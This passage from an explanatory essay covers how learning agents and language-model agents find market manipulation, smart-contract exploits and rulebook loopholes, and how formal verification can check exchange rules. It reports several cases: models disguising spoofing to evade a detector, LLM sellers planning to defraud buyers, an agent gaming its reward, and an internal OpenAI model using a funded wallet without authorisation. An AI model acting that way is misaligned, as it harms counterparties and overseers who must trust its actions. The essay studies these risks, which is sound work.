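The trader pushes the price up with many small purchases, then sells in a few large trades. The constant-product pool in the earlier sandwich example can't be exploited this way. Ignoring fees, ten small purchases move its price exactly as far as one large purchase of the same total size, so a trader who buys and then sells everything back ends up with the money they started with if no one else trades.

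Tsaknaki and colleagues rewarded a learning agent for cash flow and required it to finish with no shares, so on average it could profit only by moving the price. They compared it with a conventional method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate the strength of its effects from the same amount of data. The agent found profitable manipulation and beat the conventional method when random price movements were moderate. The conventional method did better when these movements were small, and neither found profitable manipulation when they were large.

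Noise protects a market from this kind of search because the agent can't tell whether a profit came from its action or from luck. This suggests that a learning agent would find faults in payment formulas more easily than small advantages in trading a volatile stock. JPMorgan had clear feedback in California, where the operator's daily reports showed the bank how each change to its bids had worked.

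The weakness in these experiments seems to lie in the market rather than in a particular learning method. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes a single optimised agent that developed a four-phase manipulation cycle in a market of retail traders who copy one another. A simpler neural network produced the same cycle, and the paper attributes the cycle to how trades move prices.

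### Planning agents and trend followers

Learning agents can also arrive at a joint strategy without communicating. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated learning agents that speculate using information about an asset's value. An agent that trades aggressively on this information earns more immediately but lowers the other agents' profits and its own later profits. The agents learned to trade less aggressively, and their profits stayed above the competitive level.

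Goldstein explains that the agents learned to avoid aggressive trading for different reasons depending on how noisy the market was. When there was little noise, they learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold that triggered retaliation from the other agents. When there was a lot of noise, they gave up on aggressive strategies after a few bad results. Goldstein calls the second pattern "artificial stupidity", but it still reduced competition.

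Those agents only reacted to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises a follow-up by the same three researchers, in which the agents could also plan by estimating how a trade now would affect their later opportunities. The market included trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means.

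Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. Competing speculators would buy until the price reached about $102. The planning agents kept buying above that price, and after the trend followers joined in, they sold to them at inflated prices. They could do the reverse after bad news. The agents that only reacted to past results did not produce this pattern.

Economists would expect such a scheme to fail for two reasons. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If one sells early and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. The planning agents overcame both problems with rules for responding when the price crossed certain thresholds. They had no way to communicate, and nobody had rewarded them for manipulation. When trend following was strong, their trading made the market considerably more fragile.

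The researchers did include trend followers that the agents could exploit, and they had already worked out in theory that coordinated bubbles were possible in this market. It is realistic to assume that a market contains trend followers, though, and some of them may themselves be AI systems. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran simulated auctions with agents built on fourteen language models and found that the agents based their price forecasts heavily on recent returns.

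### When researchers supply the manipulation

Other experiments began with manipulation already in place. In their summary of *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman say they programmed a spoofing strategy and gave its orders to a generative model. The model learned to make those orders resemble a market maker's while still serving the manipulation, and a second model tried to tell them from real market-making orders. Kurshan and colleagues describe the first model as having learned both to spoof and to hide its spoofing as legitimate market making, but it learned only the disguise.

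This is still a problem for anyone who relies on a detector, because the altered orders looked quite different from the originals. Kurshan and colleagues add that the contest ended reassuringly, because the model eventually had to trade as an honest market maker to keep evading detection.

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, built spoofing and a related tactic called pinging into their model. As Tsaknaki and colleagues explain, the learning agent only had to work out when those ready-made actions were profitable under different trading costs, penalties and market conditions. Such a model can help a regulator decide how large a penalty has to be, but it can't reveal an unknown exploit.

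Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. At each step, an agent could be uninvested, half invested or fully invested. All three types earned a return adjusted for risk and trading costs, with these changes:

| Agent | Change to the reward | Periods of heavy losses |
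|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageur | Extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading | Moderately frequent |
| Manipulator | Bonus for every change of position, with more weight on short-term gains | Rarest but longest |
| Herd-follower | Bonus for following recent price trends | Most frequent but short |

The manipulator traded rapidly because the researchers rewarded it for doing so. Its bonus was κ times the change in its position, while its basic reward subtracted a trading cost, c, divided by recent volatility. Ignoring gains and losses from price changes, switching back and forth increases the total reward whenever κ is greater than c divided by volatility. If trading costs 0.1% and volatility is 1%, any κ above 0.1 rewards pointless trading, and at 2% volatility the threshold falls to 0.05. This may be why short-term volatility was one of the three inputs that most influenced the manipulator's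 decisions.

The agents also couldn't manipulate the market in the ordinary sense, because their trades had no effect on prices. The losses in the table are the agents' own, so they don't show how much damage each type would do to a market. Aldridge and colleagues call the findings motivating evidence, based on one training run per configuration and visual inspection of charts. A companion paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), uses the same three kinds of reward in a market where the agents' trades move prices.

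The study also contains an accidental case of specification gaming. On two of the three cryptocurrencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing, because the penalty for volatility was so strong that the agent did best by not investing.

### Six actions instead of a thousand order types

None of the agents in these experiments had a realistic set of order types to choose from.

| Study | What the agent could choose | What the researchers supplied | Did it find manipulation unprompted? |
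|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd | Six simple trading actions | Fast traders who reacted to waiting orders | Yes |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | How much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps | A price formula that allowed manipulation | Yes |
| Dou, with Goldstein and Ji | How to trade on information about value | Trend followers and a planning method | Yes |
| Wang and Wellman | How to alter existing orders | The manipulation strategy | No |
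| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | When to trade honestly or manipulate | Ready-made manipulative actions | No |
| Aldridge and colleagues | Whether to be uninvested, half invested or fully invested | A bonus for frequent trading | No |

The experiments therefore don't show whether a learning agent would have discovered the advantage of Hide Not Slide. Testing this would require an agent that could choose among sliding instructions, in a market that tracked ranking prices and time stamps and had traders competing for the same place in the queue.

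Such a search would be much larger. Byrd's agent saw seven yes-or-no facts, which allow at most 128 situations. With six actions, it had at most 768 estimates to learn, which helps explain why ten simulated days were enough. Ten yes-or-no instructions would give it 1,024 versions of each order and 131,072 estimates, before counting its place in the queue or the orders around it. Neural networks reduce the work by applying what they learn in one situation to similar ones, but if an exploit depends on one exact combination of instructions, there may be no similar cases to learn from.

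Practising in a live market costs the agent money, and other traders may change their behaviour in response. A simulator is cheaper but contains only the quirks its programmers know about. In 2010, a simulator built from EDGX's public specifications would have ranked Hide Not Slide orders at the wrong price, so an agent trained in it could not have learned their real advantage over midpoint orders.

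A simulator can also have weaknesses that the real market lacks. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) describes strategies, some of them found by reinforcement learning, that attack the neural network generating the simulated orders. An agent that profits this way has found a fault in the simulator, so anyone who tests rules in a simulator has to check each exploit against the real system.

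Goldstein is more confident about such experiments. He argues that their results carry over to real markets more readily than those of experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't itself change how an algorithm behaves. That removes one source of error, but the simulated market can still differ from a real one in its noise, its fees and how quickly the victims learn. For example, trend followers who lose money to the same pattern every week may stop following trends.

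Exchanges have also begun to use machine learning in their own rules. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type driven by reinforcement learning, according to *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. A trader's learning agent could therefore be searching for ways to exploit an order type that also relies on machine learning.

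## What language-model agents find by reading the rules

A language-model agent can start its search for an exploit by reading the rules, rather than relying on trial and error. It looks for a use of the rules that the drafters may not have intended, then tests the idea with a small trade or a piece of code.

### From two rules to one test order

In the earlier example of a hypothetical exchange with a time-stamp loophole, a rule on page 40 of the rulebook gives an order a new time stamp when its owner changes the price. A rule on page 212 lets an owner change the size of a waiting order at any time. No rule covers the time stamp of an enlarged order. An agent that connects the two rules can guess that a tiny order might hold a place in the queue for a large one. It can test this for a few dollars at most by posting an order for one share, waiting until other traders have joined the queue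 behind it, and enlarging the order to two shares. If the second share trades ahead of the other traders' orders, the guess was right.

Reading the rules saves more money when the exploit is longer. If each attempt costs $1, a learning agent that needed 100,000 random attempts to find a five-step exploit would spend $100,000. An agent that works out the sequence from the text pays for the reading and a few tests, even if most of its guesses are wrong.

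Lawyers and traders could always do this, but they had limited time. Ten yes-or-no instructions allow 524,800 pairings of orders, and a person who checked one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than four years to check them all. Many agents can read the rules at once, and they can rule out most pairings from the text alone.

A long or obscure rulebook therefore protects a market only while reading it costs more than the reader can expect to gain. Let p be the probability that a reader finds an exploit in a set of rules, G the average gain from an exploit, and c the cost of reading and testing. The search pays when

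p × G > c.

Language models lower c, and as they improve they also raise p.

### Smart contracts as a test

Most of the measurements come from smart contracts, whose code is both the rulebook and the trading system. Researchers can copy a blockchain's state from a past moment, run an agent on the copy, and count how much money the agent takes. None of the tests described here used real funds.

The highest success rate comes from a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026, by which time the models' training data had ended. The models had to find each flaw themselves and got eight attempts per exploit. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

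Cheng and colleagues estimate that the amount of money Anthropic's newest models take in simulation has doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This estimate probably overstates how fast the underlying skill is growing, because one large contract can dominate the total. In the first version of the test, two flaws accounted for 92% of the money.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 541 real incidents from 2020 to 2026. For 200 of them, the agent had to write a working exploit, knowing which function was flawed and what type of flaw it had. Its score was its profit divided by the real attacker's, capped at 1. For example, a real attacker took $8.6 million from the SafeMoon token in 2023, so an agent that took $4.3 million from the copy would score 0.5.

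The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 43.7% and took $57.4 million in total. Each case cost $2.39 to run, or about $480 for all 200. A real attacker could not expect such a return, because the researchers had chosen contracts they knew to be vulnerable.

Huang and colleagues also rated each case by how long the exploit would take to write: under 30 minutes for easy cases and more than two hours for hard ones, which usually involve several linked protocols. The average scores of three OpenAI models show how quickly that kind of complexity has lost its protective value:

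| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 24.7% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 47.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 50.5% | 33.2% |

There are few hard cases, and the models may have seen some of the older incidents in training. Still, GPT-5.2 made no profit on any hard case, and half a year later its successor recovered a third of the attackers' profit. Newer models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

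Agents did worse when they had to find the flaw or repair it. GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% at identifying the flawed function and the type of flaw when it wasn't told where to look. Its repairs blocked the original attack in 47.9% of cases, but only 23.4% of its repairs also left every legitimate transaction working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks but broke legitimate use in nearly every case. Rule designers face the same difficulty, because they must keep the rules working for honest users while blocking exploits that have to succeed only once.

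### The tests that agents failed

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a benchmark built mostly from competitions in which auditors search contracts for flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting the flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older.

Auditing firms soon found weaknesses in the benchmark. The exploit score is based on only 24 flaws, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labelled severe that nobody could exploit in practice. OpenAI itself notes that the agents worked on a clean test blockchain, and that heavily used contracts may be harder to exploit than those in the competitions.

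The most serious challenge came in March, in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026). The paper tested five agents on 22 attacks that happened after all the models tested had been released. Each agent received a copy of the blockchain from just before each attack. None of the 110 attempts at exploitation made a profit, although the best agent identified 65% of the flaws in a separate detection test on the same incidents.

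The age of the models partly explains why one test gave 0 out of 110 and another, two months later, gave 12 out of 12. Peng and colleagues used models released by February 19, 2026. Mythos Preview is newer, and it far outperformed the Claude models of that February on the harder browser and operating-system tests that Cheng and colleagues also ran.

The help agents received also matters. Peng and colleagues gave them no hints and made them look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. The original SCONE-bench, which Anthropic later updated, gave each agent the contract's source code, a million units of the blockchain's currency and a tool for finding the best trading route. In CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was told which function to attack and scored 37.4%.

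| Test | Model | What the agent knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | The contract had a flaw | 12 of 12 exploited |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Which function was flawed, and how | 43.7% of attackers' profit on average |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | The contracts had flaws | 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Models released by February 2026 | No hints | 0 of 110 |

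A partial exploit is worth nothing to an attacker, so a little more skill or help can turn a long run of failures into successes. Past failures are therefore a poor guide to what the next model will do. A designer who tested agents on a rulebook in February 2026 and found no exploits would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

### What it costs to read everything

An attacker looking for new exploits does not know which contracts have flaws. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who built the original SCONE-bench in research programmes run with Anthropic, tested this situation in October 2025 by running agents once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws.

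The agents found two new flaws in smart contracts. In one contract, a function that was supposed to calculate a user's reward also credited the caller with extra tokens, because the programmers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only. Someone who assumed the function did only what it was meant to do would have missed this. The other contract let anyone collect fees if the token's creator had not named a recipient.

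Together the exploits were worth $3,694, and running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476. In terms of the formula above:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of finding an exploit, p | 2 in 2,849, or 0.07% |
| Average gain, G | $1,847 |
| Expected gain per contract, p × G | $1.30 |
| Cost per contract, c | $1.22 |

The profit was only 8 cents a contract. But if a human expert with the same success rate needed $100 worth of time for each contract, the average exploit would have to be worth more than $142,000 to cover the cost, compared with $1,738 for GPT-5. People could not profitably run a systematic search for exploits worth between those amounts, but agents now can.

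The threshold is also falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process per successful exploit fell by 70.2%. If the cost of reading a contract fell as much, the threshold would drop to about $520.

Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between the complexity of a contract's code and the revenue from exploiting it. Revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held. They looked only at contracts that attackers had already exploited, so complexity may still offer some protection. But the finding suggests that designers should first check the rules that control the most money, however simple those rules look.

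### From contract code to an exchange's rulebook

These results apply only partly to stock exchanges and power markets. Many flaws in smart contracts are programming mistakes, such as a missing check on who may withdraw money. In CyberChainBench, 23% of the incidents involved manipulated prices, as in the Mango Markets trade. Another 32% involved accounting errors, which resemble the flaws in the payment formulas that JPMorgan exploited in California. The other 45% have little to do with market design.

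A smart contract's code is also complete, and an agent can test an idea on a copy for free. An exchange's rulebook describes software that outsiders cannot see, and the description can be wrong, as it was at EDGX. Trading on an exchange also requires an account with a member firm, whereas anyone can send a transaction to a blockchain.

But the reading itself is similar. An agent could have found the trap in EDGA's Post Only instruction from public documents alone. The tariffs of US grid operators are also public, and a firm that already trades in such a market can test an agent's ideas with its own bids, as JPMorgan tested its traders' ideas. None of the contract benchmarks includes an order type or an electricity tariff, so they don't measure how often an agent would succeed in these markets.

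### Exploits nobody asked for

The researchers in these tests told the agents to look for exploits. An agent given an ordinary goal may also find one if its instructions don't limit how it can pursue that goal.

ExploitGym, a benchmark of ordinary software, gives a hint of this. Researchers describe one flaw in a program to an agent and ask it to break in and retrieve a secret code. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview retrieved the code in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it did not use the intended flaw. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did not use it in 21 of its 36 successes. This was not disobedience, since the agents had been asked to break in, but it shows that describing an intended route does not ensure that an agent will follow it.

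*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online marketplace in which all the buyers and sellers were agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Sellers chose both the actual and the advertised quality of their goods. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, but learned the actual quality only after paying. The platform fixed the prices, so misrepresenting quality was the only way to cheat.

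In half of the main comparison, sellers could also attach a warrant, which is a deposit that they lose if a buyer successfully challenges the advertisement. The deposit for high-quality goods was $8, and a challenge cost the buyer $1. A seller's profit on each sale was as follows:

| What the seller does | No warrant | Warrant, and the buyer challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 | $4 |
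| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$2 |

Without warrants, only the fear of bad ratings discouraged cheating. Nobody told the sellers to exploit the rating system, but when questioned before they acted, they revealed plans to do so. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when future ratings would no longer matter. The researchers detected plans to return under a new identity at a rate of 63.4%, and plans to cheat in the first rounds, before any ratings appeared, at a rate of 43.4%. The sellers showed less interest in two less profitable weaknesses.

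These percentages measure intentions, and the sellers did not necessarily carry them all out. The sales figures show that many did cheat:

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of misrepresented goods | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of sales that involved cheating fell from about 13% to 3%. The payoffs explain why. If q is the chance that a buyer challenges, cheating under a warrant earns 6 − 8q dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly when q is above 25%. But warrants were optional, so a seller could still cheat without one and hope that somebody would buy.

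The sellers' written reasoning changed too. With ratings alone, they wrote mostly about recovering from bad reviews, and some considered risky short-term strategies. With warrants, they wrote mostly about which quality to produce and how to advertise it truthfully. Lei and colleagues conclude that enforcement changes how agents reason as well as what they do. But it may simply be that sellers who cheat less get fewer bad reviews, so they have less reason to write about recovering from them. The practical result for a rule designer is the same either way, because changing the payoffs reduced cheating without any change to the model.

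The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five runs of each version and cheating varied widely between them. In further runs, sellers could exchange messages and faced financial pressure. Without warrants, misrepresented sales in these runs averaged 7 to 10 a run under each type of pressure, compared with 45.8 in the original runs. Warrants nearly eliminated cheating when the pressure came from higher platform fees or debt, but hardly reduced it during a price war.

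### An opening that GPT-5.1 missed

GPT-5.1, a newer model, did worse in a different simulated market. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used it to play both sellers and customers of an expert service. Car repair is an example of such a service, because the garage knows whether the car needs a small repair or a big one and the customer doesn't.

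Each problem is big or small with equal probability. The small repair costs the garage $2 and fixes only small problems, while the big one costs $6 and fixes both kinds. A working car is worth $10 to the customer, who can instead stay home and keep $1.60. In one version, customers can see which repair they got, so the garage has to charge the price it posted for that repair.

Standard theory predicts that garages here will set prices that earn the same profit on both repairs, to show customers that they have no reason to choose the wrong one. Prices of $3 and $7 give a profit of $1 either way. Customers who understand this should prefer a garage with these prices to any garage that earns more on one of the repairs.

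In single-round markets, the GPT-5.1 agents behaved almost in reverse:

| | Garages told to maximise profit | Garages given no goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, small and big repair | $5 and $9 | $4 and $7 |
| Garage's profit, small and big repair | $3 and $3 | $2 and $1 |
| Repair that pays the garage more | Neither | Small |
| Customer's expected gain in theory | $3 | $1 |
| Customers who came | None | All |

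The customers chose the lower prices, even though those prices gave garages a reason to do the small repair every time. A customer would then pay $4 for a 50% chance of a working car. The average gain would be $1, less than the $1.60 from staying at home. Erlei and Meub found that customers generally judged prices by how high they were and ignored how the difference in profit between repairs would affect the garage's choice.

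The sellers were no better at strategy, but they cheated readily. When not told to care about customers, they planned to defraud them in almost every case where the rules allowed it. Even sellers who earned the same on both repairs often intended to do the wrong one, so the customers who stayed away may have been right to do so, though their reasoning was wrong. When the same agents met for 16 rounds and customers could see which repair they got, sellers with no assigned goal did too small a repair on every big problem. Human sellers in an earlier experiment with the same rules did so 53% of the time.

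In this market, GPT-5.1 immediately found the obvious way to cheat but missed an opening that depends on working out what the other side will infer from a price. A designer therefore can't assume that agents will respond to a subtle incentive the way economic theory predicts, whether that incentive creates a loophole or is meant to encourage honesty.

The model's age does not explain this failure. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the same month as Claude Opus 4.5, which exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in the original SCONE-bench. The older GPT-4o planned its exits in the reputation market. The tasks differ in how much feedback they give. An agent attacking a contract can test its idea on a copy and, if it fails, keep trying for an hour. The garages had to commit to a posted price, and in the single-round version they had no second chance. Newer models may do better in the repair market,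 but GPT-5.1 did not learn to use prices as a signal from more rounds alone.

### How much trading firms delegate

What agents can do in a test is different from what trading firms let them do. Nearly half of surveyed firms use generative AI in production (Lyudvig, 2026, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*). Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer at the investment manager Acadian, says the firm's AI-driven execution works under human oversight (Lyudvig, 2026, *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*).

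St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, reports that traders think agents are far from replacing them. Their reported reasons are the risk that an agent goes rogue and the value of relationships between people, not an inability of models to find loopholes.

Cryptocurrency firms expect faster change. Bots already trade on crypto exchanges. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics company Nansen, said in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028.

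The traders' caution is good evidence about who makes the trading decisions, but weaker evidence about whether models help find exploits. A firm can ask a model to read a rulebook, let a person choose the most promising idea, and code the strategy by hand, and it would still report that a human makes all its trading decisions. Human oversight would stop an exploit only if the person objected to it, and a trader whose bonus depends on profit may not.

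### No confirmed case in a live market

No public report appears to have traced a live exploit of a market's rules to an AI agent acting on its own. The nearest documented incident was a breach of permission rather than an exploit of market rules. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model needed tokens to pay the fees on a test version of Ethereum. It failed to get free ones, so it used a funded wallet without authorisation. The tokens had little real value, but the incident happened outside a benchmark, and nobody had asked the model to take anything.

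The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Four days after Xiao and colleagues' agents found the flaw in the fee contract, a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000. The blockchain recorded the transactions, but not whether a person or a model had found the flaw. An exchange would have the same problem, because its records identify the firm that sent an order but not whether a person or a model came up with the strategy.

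## Writing the rules so that a computer can check them

Once agents can read a long rulebook with little effort, a rule designer has to find out what the rules allow before traders do. One way is to write the rules as a formal specification, a statement in a mathematical language that software can run and check. A program called a prover can then search for situations where the rules produce a result the designer didn't want, including situations nobody would have thought to test.

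### From a sentence to a counterexample

Take the hypothetical exchange that lets traders enlarge a waiting order but has no rule about the time stamp of the enlarged order. The designer could find the loophole in four steps:

1. Translate the rule. A formal language demands a result for every case, so the designer has to write down what happens to the time stamp. Suppose they copy what the software does and let the order keep the old one.
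2. State a property that the rules must have. Here, no share may trade ahead of a share that someone else bid for earlier at the same price.
3. Ask the prover for a counterexample, which is a situation where the property fails. It might answer that Ann bids for 1 share at 9:45:00, Ben bids for 100 at 9:45:01, and Ann enlarges her bid to 5,000 at 9:45:02. Her 4,999 new shares then trade before Ben's 100.
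4. Repair the rule and ask again until the prover finds a proof. Then compare the live system with the specification, because the software may do something else.

*The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (Garg and Sarswat, 2022) describes a real exchange whose rule closes this loophole. An order on that exchange keeps its time stamp if its owner makes it smaller, but gets a new one if the owner makes it larger or changes its price.

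A prover reasons about all cases together instead of trying them one at a time. *Transparent Order Priority and Pricing*, a white paper from Aesthetic Integration, the company that makes a prover called Imandra, gives a simple example. A program answers "true" for any number greater than 5, and the property to prove is that it answers "true" for every number greater than 10. A tester who tried 11, 12, 13 and so on would never finish, but a line of algebra proves the property for all numbers. Provers apply the same kind of reasoning to programs thousands of lines long. Sometimes they find neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the designer still doesn't know whether the property holds.

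### What to ask of a dark pool

Aesthetic Integration (now Imandra) tried this on the UBS dark pool a few months after UBS settled with the SEC. In *Case Study*, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015) translated the pool's June 1, 2015 filing into about 800 lines of code. Two of the properties they wrote down correspond to practices the SEC had punished.

One property concerns sub-penny prices, which include fractions of a cent. Whatever orders and settings the pool starts with, no waiting order may have such a price once it has processed every message. The filing contained a weaker promise, that sub-penny *executions* would not occur except at the midpoint. Checking only executions would miss the illegal fixed-price orders from UBS's router whenever those orders traded at the midpoint.

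The other property is that a match must not depend on anything the pool has not disclosed, such as who sent the order. The designer can't delete the sender's identity, because the pool needs it for legitimate purposes, such as stopping a fund from trading with itself. Ignatovich and Passmore instead compare two imaginary copies of the pool, which may differ in any way except that their best buy and sell orders must be alike in every respect that the filing lists as a reason to block a trade. The rules have the property if, in every such comparison, either both copies trade or neither does.

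The restriction UBS placed on high-frequency traders fails this test. In both copies, a UBS algorithm bids $50.00 and a seller offers at $50.00. The orders trade in the copy where the seller is a pension fund's broker, but not in the copy where the seller is a firm on UBS's list. The prover would report this pair as a counterexample.

But it could do so only if the code it examined contained the restriction. A model built from documents that didn't mention the restriction would have passed. A secret feature is by definition missing from the published design, though Ignatovich and Passmore present the problem as one their tool detects in a design. To find such a feature, someone has to examine the real software or compare the pool's actual trades with the model.

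These checks can also require a lot of analysis. To decide whether client information could affect prices on a simple exchange, Aesthetic Integration (2015) had to analyse more than 400,000 separate regions of possible behaviour.

### Three orders and no first place

Ignatovich and Passmore had not planned to check whether the pool's ranking made sense. They found the problem while translating it.

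The filing distinguished firm orders, which can trade at once, from conditional orders. A conditional order expresses interest, and the pool invites its owner to confirm when a possible match appears. As the two founders read the filing, the pool ranked orders at the same price as follows:

- Between a firm order and a conditional one, the earlier comes first. If they arrived at the same moment, the firm order wins.
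- Between two conditional orders, the larger comes first.

Each rule is reasonable. Now suppose three traders want to buy at $10.00:

| Order | Type | Shares | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm | 200 | Second |
| B | Conditional | 500 | Third |
| C | Conditional | 300 | First |

Order A beats order B because A arrived earlier. B beats order C because B is larger. C beats A because C arrived earlier. Every order loses to another, so none is first.

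Mathematicians call a ranking transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Sorting software relies on this. Without it, the software still produces a queue, but the queue depends on how the programmer wrote the sorting routine. Three different queues look correct to a routine that only compares neighbours:

| Queue | Why it looks sorted | Who has a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A beats B, B beats C | C, which beats A |
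| B, C, A | B beats C, C beats A | A, which beats B |
| C, A, B | C beats A, A beats B | B, which beats C |

Suppose the software places each new order by starting at the back of the queue and moving it forward past every order it beats. The resulting queue is C, A, B. If the software instead starts at the front and stops at the first order the new one beats, the queue is B, C, A. A programmer could switch methods to save a microsecond and, without changing any rule, put a different trader first.

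Traders can also exploit a cycle. Suppose the software picks the best conditional order and then compares it with the best firm order. Before B arrives, C ranks first because it came before A. When B arrives, it replaces C as the best conditional order and then loses to A. A's owner could therefore jump ahead of C by sending B, a large conditional order that they never intend to confirm.

The designer could repair the rule in at least two ways. The pool could rank all orders by time and ignore size, which would remove B's size advantage. Or it could put every firm order ahead of every conditional order at the same price, in which case C would lose the advantage of having arrived first. A prover can confirm that either version is transitive, but the designer has to choose between them.

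In a version that Imandra published as a worked example, the prover found its own counterexample in 0.042 seconds. It was a market with a best bid of $2,439 and a best offer of minus $2,437. The negative offer was possible because nobody had specified that prices must be positive. The cycle also occurs at ordinary prices, but a designer has to check each counterexample for unrealistic values like these before changing a rule because of it.

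It is less clear how much we can conclude about UBS from this. Ignatovich and Passmore sell the tool, and they wrote the analysis for a competition that UBS ran and they won. They had not seen the pool's software or asked UBS what the filing meant. One could also read the size rule as deciding only which owners receive invitations first, in which case there may never have been a single queue containing all three orders. The analysis does not show that any trader lost money.

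Still, a filing that supports both readings is inadequate. Ignatovich and Passmore point out that if the pool's software did something more sensible than the filing described, that would be a serious problem too. The SEC had just penalised EDGA and EDGX for that kind of mismatch.

### Proving that only one outcome is allowed

Academic groups have gone further with simpler markets. Garg and Sarswat used Coq, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written by a person. They showed that three properties completely determine what an ordinary exchange must do with each order:

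- Positive spread: no two waiting orders could trade with each other.
- Price-time priority: if an order trades, every waiting order with a better claim trades in full.
- Conservation: the exchange never loses, invents or alters an order.

Suppose a bid for 300 shares at $10.00 is waiting, with a later bid for 200 shares behind it at the same price. Someone then offers 400 shares at $10.00.

| What the exchange does | Property it breaks |
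|---|---|
| Nothing, and adds the offer to the book | Positive spread |
| Gives each bidder 200 shares | Price-time priority |
| Fills the first bid, gives the second bidder 100 shares and deletes the rest of that bid | Conservation |
| Fills the first bid, gives the second bidder 100 shares and keeps the rest of that bid waiting | None |

Garg and Sarswat proved that the three properties allow exactly one outcome in every case, so a regulator of such a market would need no fourth rule about matching. They also wrote a matching program and proved that it has all three properties. Anyone with an exchange's records can run the same orders through this program and compare the trades. If the trades differ, the exchange has violated at least one of the properties or its records are wrong.

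They tried this on two stocks from a real exchange, with about 15,000 to 16,000 instructions each. One matched, but the other's log contained an instruction to delete an order before the order itself.

Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Double Auctions*, did the same for call auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a while and then trades them all at one price, often at the start of the day. They checked the 100 largest stocks on one exchange and found mismatches in three. In each, an order to sell at any price had gone unfilled, and the mismatch disappeared when they removed that order. The raw data included an update to each of these orders with the auction's exact price and its time to the microsecond. No trader could plausibly have sent that update, so the researchers suspect the exchange's own system was applying a rule they didn't know about.

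A mismatch gives an investigator a place to start. In these cases, it led within a few steps to something odd that ordinary testing would probably have missed, although neither study caught an exchange cheating.

Until recently the method was too slow for a busy exchange. An earlier verified program needed a few days to match ten million orders. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, cut this to a couple of minutes, which makes a nightly check practical. They also found and filled serious gaps in the specification of a component in Coq's standard library. A verified program can still be wrong if a specification it relies on has gaps like these.

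The larger limitation is that these models give each order only one price and one time stamp, so they can't represent Hide Not Slide, which has separate displayed and ranked prices. Garg and Sarswat also left out iceberg orders, which display only part of their size, because their priority depends on more than price and time. Yet complex orders like these most need checking. *Formalization of Automated Trading Systems* (2019), an earlier attempt to put an exchange's rules into logic, notes that violations often come from unforeseen interactions between order types and lists several venues that were penalized for violations.

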